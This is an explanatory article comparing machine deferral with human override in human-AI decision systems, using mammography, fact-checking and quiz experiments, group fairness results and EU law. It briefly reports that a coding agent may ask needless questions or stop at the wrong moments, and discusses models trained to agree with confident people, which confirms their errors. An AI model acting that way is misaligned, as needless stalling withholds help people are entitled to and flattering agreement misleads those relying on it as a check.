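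ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the trial's earlier results showed 44% fewer readings, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two, and 29% more cancers found. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that women benefit, so the final results concern interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

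HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. That is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to support a more modest conclusion, which it did: AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. That is still a substantial result, because AI-supported screening used little more than half the readings. Its sensitivity was significantly higher than the 73.8% for double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

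Because the AI both allocated the readings and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the two effects. The marks may have improved detection enough to make up for losing the second reader. A hospital that copied only the allocation rule might get worse results.

### Agents that stop to ask

Field results outside medicine are scarce. The fraud detection experiments described earlier used simulated analysts, and no bank appears to have published results from a deferral system in use. Palomba and colleagues mention systems for scoring sleep recordings and assessing credit, but give no field results for either.

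More data is available on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and may stop partway to consult a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the study's summary, which the investment association CFA UK reprinted. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones.

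| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
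| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of these stops are deferral in the sense used for X-rays, where the human's answer becomes the system's answer. When the agent offers a choice or seeks approval, a person makes one decision and the agent carries on. When it asks about a vague request or a missing password, it is collecting side information, which the rejector in an ordinary deferral system cannot do.

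People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.

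The study counts the agent's questions but doesn't measure whether they were worth asking. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The interruptions in which people supplied missing context may include cases where the agent should have asked for it. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping and interrupting. The data end in early 2026, several model generations ago.

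## Should the machine allocate the case, or should the human override the machine?

Radiologists in the German screening study rejected more than half of the alerts the AI showed them. They could do so because they made the final decision on every scan. Under deferral, they would never have read the scans the model handled itself. Which arrangement produces fewer errors depends on what information the decider has about each case and how well the decider uses it.

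### What each decider knows

A rejector decides who handles a case using only the model's confidence and the human's average record on similar cases. A human who can override the model also knows how sure they are about the current case.

Suppose every film shows either a mass or a clear lung, and the model is right on 80% of them. The radiologist knows the patient's history for half the films and is right on 95% of those, but on only 55% of the rest. The two halves can't be told apart from the films alone, and the radiologist's errors are independent of the model's.

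| Arrangement | What happens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The radiologist's average is 75%, so the model keeps every film | 80% |
| Ideal override | The radiologist's answer stands on the first half and the model's on the second | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% |
| Radiologist who always trusts themselves | The radiologist's answer stands on every film | 75% |

The advantage of overriding comes entirely from the variation in the radiologist's accuracy. If the radiologist were right on 75% of every type of film, only the radiologist would be right on 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of films, and only the model would be right on 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%. The radiologist should then accept the model's answer whenever they disagree, and accuracy would be 80%, as with deferral. If the radiologist were right on 90% of every type, both arrangements would always use the radiologist's answer.

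The radiologist's accuracy has to be higher than the model's on some cases and lower on others, not just vary. A radiologist who was right on 78% of one half of the cases and 72% of the other should still accept the model's answer every time.

The 87.5% also assumes that the radiologist always knows which half a film belongs to. Let f be the share of the harder half on which they wrongly feel sure and keep their own answer, and g the share of the easier half on which they needlessly accept the model's. Accuracy in percent is then

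87.5 − 12.5f − 7.5g.

If the radiologist wrongly feels sure on 60% of the harder half, the advantage over deferral disappears, even if they make no mistakes of the other kind. If their certainty is uninformative, so that f and g are both 0.5, accuracy is 77.5%, lower than if the model read every film.

A better rejector can't reach 87.5% from the films alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rejector must be calibrated finely enough to locate where each party is better. No rejector can be calibrated that finely when the human uses information that the system can't observe. The drawback of overriding is that the radiologist has to read all the films, whereas in this example deferral would leave them none.

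### When automation beats an informed human

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to measure how close people come to the ideal and to use the result to decide which cases the machine should keep. The figures here come from their August 2026 version.

Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. An AI gives a calibrated probability x that it is true. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The machine should decide alone wherever

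V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

and a person should decide elsewhere. For example, if people who see a probability of 90% are right on only 85% of such statements, the machine should keep them.

Automation can never reduce errors if the human is perfectly Bayesian, meaning that they weigh all their evidence by the laws of probability, though it could save them time. They could always ignore their own evidence and give the answer the AI favours, which would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). They would depart from that answer only when their own evidence made the other one more likely, and on average that can't lower their accuracy. So where automation does reduce errors, people must be misusing what they know.

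The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. People who see "70%" would then do as well as people whose message means "either 50% or 90%, equally likely". If the assumption holds, researchers can measure V(x) once and use it to predict the results of untested arrangements.

The shape of V(x) also shows whether to give people the exact probability. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 40% and the other half 60%. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they learn only that the average is 50%, their accuracy is V(0.5). When V is convex (curves upward), exact figures lead to accuracy at least as high as any vaguer message does.

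### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could search the web, which the AI could not. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each statement whether it was true.

Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. Where the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Where it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. People's accuracy was an approximately convex function of the AI's probability, so the best policy was to let the AI decide outside those bounds and show people the exact probability inside them.

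Agarwal and colleagues tested that policy and four others in September 2024 with new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in all.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, don't show it on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
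| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The 73.5% is the first stage's own result, since that stage used the same policy.)

When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the machine decided the cases it was confident about, showing people the probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI had therefore helped people mostly on statements where always following it would have made them even more accurate. Letting people override the machine on every statement was also slower, taking about 45 seconds per statement, compared with an average of 20 across all statements under the best policy.

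The prediction for people without the AI was 1.6 points too low. Statements that the AI judged confidently were probably easier for people too, so people's accuracy depended on more than the probability they saw. This violates the method's assumption, but only slightly, and the ranking of the main policies held.

To test whether a better override rule would have helped, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that combined the AI's probability with the one people reported after seeing it. The formula reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from selective automation. People's certainty was a poor guide here, unlike in the two-option example, where the radiologist felt sure on exactly the films where they were more accurate than the model. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. People might still have had useful knowledge that their reports didn't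 capture, and experts might have judged their own certainty better.

### Too much faith in oneself, or too little in the machine

People can give the AI's evidence too little influence in two ways. They can undervalue it, or they can overvalue their own. A simple formula separates the two:

odds of "true" = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (person's own odds)ᶜ.

Odds are the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". A Bayesian uses b = c = 1 if the two sources are independent and if true and false statements are equally common. Agarwal and colleagues compare their participants' weights with those of professional radiologists in a 2023 study by Agarwal and others.

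Suppose the AI gives 80% for "true", which is odds of 4, while the person's own evidence points to 30%, or odds of 0.43.

| | Weight on the AI, b | Weight on own evidence, c | Combined probability of "true" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 63% | True |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.80 | 1.60 | 44% | False |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% | False |

Both groups overrode the AI when they shouldn't have, but for different reasons. The radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight but mostly disregarded the AI's. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence nearly enough weight but were far too confident in their own judgment. In a fuller analysis of the fact-checkers that they had not planned in advance, Agarwal and colleagues found that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would raise it by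 only 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. If that is right, evidence of the AI's accuracy would help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they are wrong. They evidently did not learn enough from the feedback after each statement. In the 2023 study, withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists improved accuracy on some cases.

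Laziness played a smaller part. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but the quality of their own evidence fell only slightly. DeepMind's raters made the opposite error on a similar task: they adopted wrong verdicts too readily. But they saw written reasoning, not just a number.

### What a stronger model changes

Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how the policies would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They ran it with web access on 5,000 of the statements.

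| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would add less than half a point. Most of those statements lie near the edges of the range where people should decide, so the person and the machine are about equally likely to be right. Giving people the final decision on every statement would now be more than three points worse than using the AI alone.

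These predictions assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model just as they responded to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024. People who had learned how good the new model was might override it less. The model's true score may also be higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that were checked came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

### Letting people choose what to hand over

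A person can also choose which cases to give the machine, without seeing its answer. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared this with delegation by the AI. People recruited online labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories for each. The AI gave a photograph to a person if its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

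| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |

Letting people delegate cases produced worse results than using the AI for everything, but letting the AI delegate brought accuracy close to 89.9%. That is the accuracy of a perfect division, in which every case that either the person or the AI would get right is answered correctly. Only three of 146 people made the AI's results worse by working with it.

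The researchers calculated the 87.0% by combining answers afterwards. Everyone in that group had labelled all 100 photographs, so nobody faced a queue of only hard ones. The comparison still shows that the AI's confidence could be used to identify photographs where people could help.

Fügener and colleagues then ran a second experiment to find out why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as they liked, people in a second group were advised to delegate any photograph they rated below 4, and for a third group the program delegated those photographs automatically.

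| Group | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 34% | 77.5% |

People followed the advice, so they were not simply averse to the AI. But even the enforced rule did no better than the AI alone. People's certainty was somewhat related to their accuracy. In the free-choice group, they were right on 87% of the photographs they rated 4 for certainty and kept, and on 43% of those they rated 1. But on photographs that most people found hard, where knowing when to delegate matters most, average certainty bore no clear relation to difficulty. Showing another group the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph made no detectable difference to how they delegated.

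Experts with something at stake did better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI programs. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without consulting its team, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute the AI for the rest of the game. One AI was 90% confident that a description beginning with a large-headed man in a top hat referred to Willy Wonka. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI immediately.

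Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting an AI. Together the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they made 73% of their muting decisions later than ideal. Muting is easier than delegating single cases, because a team only has to judge an AI's general reliability after watching it play.

On other questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with their confidence and explanations, and then made a final choice. The team could therefore always override the AIs, and it did better than either the humans or the AIs alone. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and let a wrong one mislead them in 1.7%. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had started with it, which no deferral rule could achieve.

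The teams' main mistake was keeping a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it. If one of the two AIs endorsed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The setting favoured collaboration, because the organisers wrote the questions so that each side's strengths would cover the other's weaknesses.

### How often does override work?

Pooled results look more like the photograph experiment than the quiz. In the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so these results are mostly about override and don't show that allocation is better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided subtasks between human and AI in advance, and their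 average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The meta-analysis's explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That fits the quiz players, but it is a hypothesis, because these experiments didn't vary people's ability to judge their own answers separately from their skill.

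The design of the experiments may also have held people back. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies that told people whether they had been right. When people got this feedback, explanations were associated with the combination outperforming the better of the human and the AI alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with the combination doing worse than the better of the two. The studies differ in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause of these differences. Feedback wasn't enough for the people who delegated photographs or for the online fact-checkers, so its effect may depend on the task or on how long people have to learn.

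### Why high confidence is not enough

The theorem of Peng and colleagues, described earlier, implies that even a person with perfectly calibrated confidence can override badly. The only exception is an agent who is completely certain.

Suppose the radiologist reports 95% confidence on 100 films and is right on 95 of them. The model may agree on those 95 and be right on the other five. An override changes the result only where the two disagree, so all five of the radiologist's overrides would be wrong. This can't happen at 100% confidence, because a calibrated person makes no errors there. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes.

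Independence also removes the problem. In the two-option example, the radiologist and the model disagree on 23% of the films in the easier half, and the radiologist is right in 83% of those disagreements. In the quiz, where independence did not hold, using the AI's stated confidence to choose the right answer when humans and AIs disagreed worked little better than chance.

A hospital can't assume independence, but it can keep a record of disagreements and how they turned out. Radiologists who feel sure should go on overriding the model if they are right in 80% of these disagreements, but should stop if they are right in only 40%, however well calibrated they are in general. Peng and colleagues conclude that any guarantee that doesn't assume independence requires a joint record of this kind.

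### Evidence that counts twice

Another problem arises when the human and the model rely on the same evidence. A radiologist may suspect a mass because of a faint shadow, and the model may report a mass because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the model's report as new evidence, they count the shadow twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the benefit of assistance as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty grows with overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. If people ignore overlap, the best arrangement changes as the AI improves:

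- With low overlap, people should use the AI's advice until the AI becomes good enough to decide alone.
- With intermediate overlap, people should work without a weak AI, use a better one, and give way to a very strong one.
- With high overlap, advice never helps, so decisions should pass directly from unaided people to the AI.

The final step to automation assumes that people never learn to use the advice better.

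*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the size of the effect. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time alone gets advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the two have no evidence in common and the person adds the AI's evidence to their own, accuracy rises to about 84%. If the person already has all the evidence the AI uses but still adds it, accuracy falls to about 79%, whereas a Bayesian would ignore the redundant advice and stay at 80%.

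In this model, distrusting the AI can protect a person's accuracy. Someone who gives the AI full weight can become less accurate as the AI improves once overlap exceeds 50%. For someone who gives it 0.285 of that weight, this can happen only once overlap exceeds about 86%.

Kong and colleagues estimated the 0.285 from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small version of Llama. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, yet GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people it assisted. Giving GPT-4o's evidence the right weight would have recovered about 2.6 points, while the same correction with the weaker model would have gained almost nothing. The researchers could measure the harm from distrust, but overlap was too low in these data to show how much double-counting harms people in practice.

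### Models trained around the override

If people will make the final decision, developers can train the model to suit how people use its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the confident cases. A model that often disagrees with people when they are confident is therefore followed less often when they are unsure and need its help.

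Suppose a radiologist gives each film one of two labels. The radiologist feels confident on half the films and is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. A model is right on 95% of each half, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The two disagree on 14% of the confident half, so the radiologist follows the model on 86% of the other half, matching their rate of agreement. Accuracy on that other half is 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 60% = 90.1%, and overall accuracy is about 90%.

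Two models could replace the single one. The first agrees with the radiologist on the confident half, and the second gives the same 95% accurate advice as before on the rest. The radiologist now always follows the advice when unsure, and overall accuracy rises to 92.5%, even though the advice on the confident half has become less accurate.

Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that a single model generally can't be best at both jobs, and propose a rule for switching between two models without measuring the person's confidence. They report accuracy up to 9% higher than with a standard model. Their image test used real people's accuracy and confidence but simulated their responses to the advice.

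A serious drawback of the proposal is that the system would tend to confirm the radiologist's error on films where the radiologist is confidently wrong. This matters because confident people sometimes change their minds, although the proposal assumes they never do. The quiz teams became much harder to correct once an AI had endorsed their mistake. A hospital that relies on the model as a second check would lose that check on the films where the radiologist is least likely to ask for one.

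### The case for override

One reason to let people override the machine is that they sometimes know rare facts that a deferral rule doesn't account for. The rule learns from averages, and a fact that matters in two films out of 1,000 hardly changes the radiologist's average accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 980 of 1,000 films, and the radiologist corrects two of its errors because she knows those films belong to other patients. If she also reverses 1% of the model's 980 correct answers, the hospital loses about ten correct diagnoses to gain two. Allowing overrides for rare facts helps only if people reserve them for those cases, much as Peng and colleagues recommend.

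Another reason to let the human override the machine is that the model can't detect some changes in its inputs. It could often detect the change when Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of their photographs. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, but its confidence also fell on many photographs. Delegating those with confidence below 50% to people brought accuracy to about 63%, well above the AI or people alone. Deferral doesn't help when confidence stays high, as with the overexposed film that got a probability of 99.995%. A radiologist who looked at that film would probably see that something was wrong, but under deferral nobody would look. None of these experiments measured how often people notice such failures in a long run of good answers.

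Finally, a society may want people to make certain decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate and no law requires it. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control when the AI delegates. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the last word on every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, and would lower it by an estimated 3.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a task where people are better than the machine, as with the birds, giving them the last word may not lower accuracy at all.

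The two arrangements can also be combined. Under the best policy in the fact-checking experiment, the machine decided the cases it was confident about, and people could disagree with it on the rest.

| Condition | Favours allocation by the machine | Favours override by the human |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more accurate overall | The machine, especially where it is confident | The human |
| People's certainty | A poor guide to whether they are right | A good guide, above all when they disagree with the machine |
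| What only the human knows | Little, or something the rejector can learn about | Decisive facts that never reach the system |
| Shared evidence | People would count it twice | People mostly add something new |
| Records | Many past cases with both parties' answers and the truth | Few past cases, but prompt feedback from which people learn |
| Unfamiliar cases | The model's confidence falls | The model stays confident, but people can see the problem |
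| Human time | Enough for a fraction of the cases | Enough to look properly at every case |
| Authority | People accept a machine's decision on routine cases | A person has to make each decision |

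## Who bears the errors, and who is answerable, when cases are split?

A system can make fewer errors overall while getting worse for one group of patients. Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients' chest X-rays for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so many training X-rays with fluid also showed a tube, and the model has partly learned to look for the tube. Of these patients, 100 have fluid but no tube, because nobody has treated them yet. The hospital lets the model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold.

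| Patients | Films | Errors if the model answers all | Films above the threshold | Errors on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no tube | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 (5%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| All | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 750 | 42 (5.6%) |

The threshold nearly halves the overall error rate but raises the rate for untreated patients from 60% to 70%. When no tube is visible, the model often predicts with high confidence that there is no fluid, so its errors on this group tend to pass the threshold.

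The number of untreated patients with a wrong label still falls, from 60 to 35, because the model answers only half of their films. If a radiologist reads all the withheld films with 90% accuracy, the final count is 40 errors for untreated patients and 27 for everyone else. Errors then fall by a third for untreated patients and by 40% for the others. If the withheld films are left in a queue instead, half of the untreated patients have to wait, compared with 22% of the others.

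### Confident errors

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data, including chest X-rays with the tube problem. They chose five datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading shortcuts, so their results show that the pattern can occur but don't measure how often it does. They grouped cases by true label and whether the shortcut was present.

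Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. The results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, were mixed:

- On photographs of faces, where the task was to name the hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one followed from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

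Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. In the X-ray example, untreated patients would then have an error rate of 43% instead of 70%. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group than the imaginary ones.

The explanation uses each answer's margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use for two-label problems, a confidence of 0 means a 50% probability and 1 means about 88%. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving confident right answers above 1 and confident errors below −1. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres.

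| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 96% |
| +0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

Jones and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of symmetric distributions, where a higher threshold helps any group that starts above 50% accuracy and hurts any group that starts below it. Even a group that gains may fall further behind, as in the second row, where the threshold cuts the error rate by a fifth, compared with nearly three-quarters in the first. The theorem doesn't cover lopsided distributions, such as that of the worst group on the X-rays. That group started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased.

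Since the starting accuracy matters so much, one remedy is to make it more equal across groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. The worst group's accuracy then rose as coverage fell, at about the rate of the random reference, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and one other dataset. The method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new ones. This is essential here because the hospital doesn't yet know who has fluid, so it cannot set a separate threshold for patients with untreated fluid.

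### How a fair expert can make a system less fair

Passing the withheld cases to an unbiased person does not necessarily close the gap. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A language model estimated which tweets were in African-American English. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates, meaning how much more often the system flagged harmless tweets in that dialect than other harmless tweets.

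| Who decides | Gap |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.226 |
| Simulated expert, equally accurate on both kinds of tweet | 0.03 |
| Classifier and that expert, split by confidence | 0.449 |
| Simulated expert, less accurate on the other tweets | 0.084 |
| Classifier and that expert, split by confidence | 0.151 |

The first expert is equally accurate on everything, so the system defers whatever the classifier is unsure about. This can double the gap in wrongly flagged tweets. Suppose the classifier alone flags 50 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 28 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 22 points. It is confident about 48 of the first 50 errors, but only two of the other 28. The system defers ten tweets in the dialect and 40 of the others, and the expert wrongly flags 5% of the deferred tweets in each group. The system then wrongly flags 48 + 0.5 = 48.5 tweets in the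 dialect and 2 + 2 = 4 of the others, a gap of 44.5 points.

Neither group is worse off in this example, but almost all of the expert's help went to one of them. In the experiment, the second expert probably narrowed the gap by treating the other tweets worse, which would not have helped people writing in African-American English. Judging the result therefore requires each group's error rate as well as the gap. Unlike these simulated experts, real moderators might also share the classifier's bias. Mozannar and Sontag's training method did not reduce the gap significantly compared with the confidence split.

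### What a fairness constraint costs

Because fair parts can make an unfair whole, a fairness constraint has to apply to the system's final answers. Madras and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss, so that training minimises

system errors + λ × (gap in false positives + gap in false negatives),

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap.

Some changes narrow the gap between groups without lowering accuracy. If the rejector overestimates the classifier's accuracy on one dialect, correcting the estimate sends more tweets in that dialect to the expert, which reduces both the errors and the gap. Once the estimates are right, narrowing the gap further means accepting more errors overall. Suppose a hospital has 100 films from each of two groups, and a radiologist has time for 100 films in all. On group A, the model is right on 70% of films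 and the radiologist on 80%. On group B, the figures are 80% and 95%.

| Largest gap allowed in error rates | Films read, A and B | Errors, A and B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 and 100 | 30 and 5 | 35 |
| 10 points | 60 and 40 | 24 and 14 | 38 |
| None | 100 and 0 | 20 and 20 | 40 |

Full equality means ten fewer errors in group A and 15 more in group B. Each point taken off the gap adds 0.2 errors to the total, so a penalty of less than 0.2 errors per point changes nothing and a larger one produces full equality. If the radiologist had time for all 200 films, there would be 20 errors in group A and 5 in group B. The only way to equalise them would then be to stop reading group B's films, which would harm 15 patients and help nobody. A hospital might reasonably prefer to limit the worse-off group's error rate instead of the gap.

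Such a rule also has to know or infer each person's group. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) criticizes the method of Madras and colleagues for needing each new patient's group, and proposes one that doesn't. It also notes that the standard fairness benchmarks for medical images leave out deferral, so there is little comparable evidence on the drawbacks of these constraints with real doctors. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns of a privacy risk, since the pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information about loan applicants, for example.

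European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the EU's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to extend that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

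### What European law requires

Selective automation leaves some people without a human decision. In the earlier example, the radiologist read 200 of 1,000 films, and the other 800 patients received labels that nobody had checked. Two European rules are relevant here.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

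Article 22 applies to each decision, so sending other people's cases to a human does not make an automated refusal lawful. A token signature does not make it lawful either, because the test, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *Explaining automated decision-making*, is whether a human was meaningfully involved. Rijo links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It is less clear how the article applies to deferral, because an overseer who never sees the films the model labels itself has no chance to reverse a wrong label.

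Article 14 does not apply yet because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| Rule | Applies to | From |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | May 2018 |
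| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (before the amendment, 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (before the amendment, 2 August 2027) |

Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the revision would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi later welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the Commission's change.

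A further draft by the Council of the EU (2026), from May, keeps the right but loosens the contract exception, so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. This matters for selective automation because a company that always has a human available for some cases may struggle to argue that automating the rest is "necessary". The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament's is due in February. The two must then agree, and the 2018 text applies until they do.

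### Should a person have the last word on every case?

The earlier reasons for letting people override the machine, such as rare facts and a society's wish to have people make certain decisions, also support having a person decide every case. A person can also explain the decision to those it affects. A radiologist reading the untreated patients' films would look for the fluid itself and probably catch many of the 35 errors that passed the threshold.

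The counterargument is that a required signature guarantees very little. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the last word on every statement made the results less accurate. Lack of time is part of the problem. A radiologist with ten hours for 1,000 films can spend three minutes on each of the 200 that the model defers, but only 36 seconds on each film if all 1,000 need a signature. Patients with the hardest films would then lose most of the radiologist's attention so that the other 800 films could each get a brief look.

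Nominal review also shifts blame from the hospital to the radiologist. The hospital chose the software and the threshold, which largely determine which patients get the errors. But if a radiologist has to approve every label in half a minute, the radiologist is the one who signed off on the mistakes that follow. Deferral can also be unfair to radiologists if the hospital judges them by their raw error rates, since they receive the harder films. A fair review would compare them with colleagues on similar films, and hold the hospital responsible for errors on the films it left to the model.

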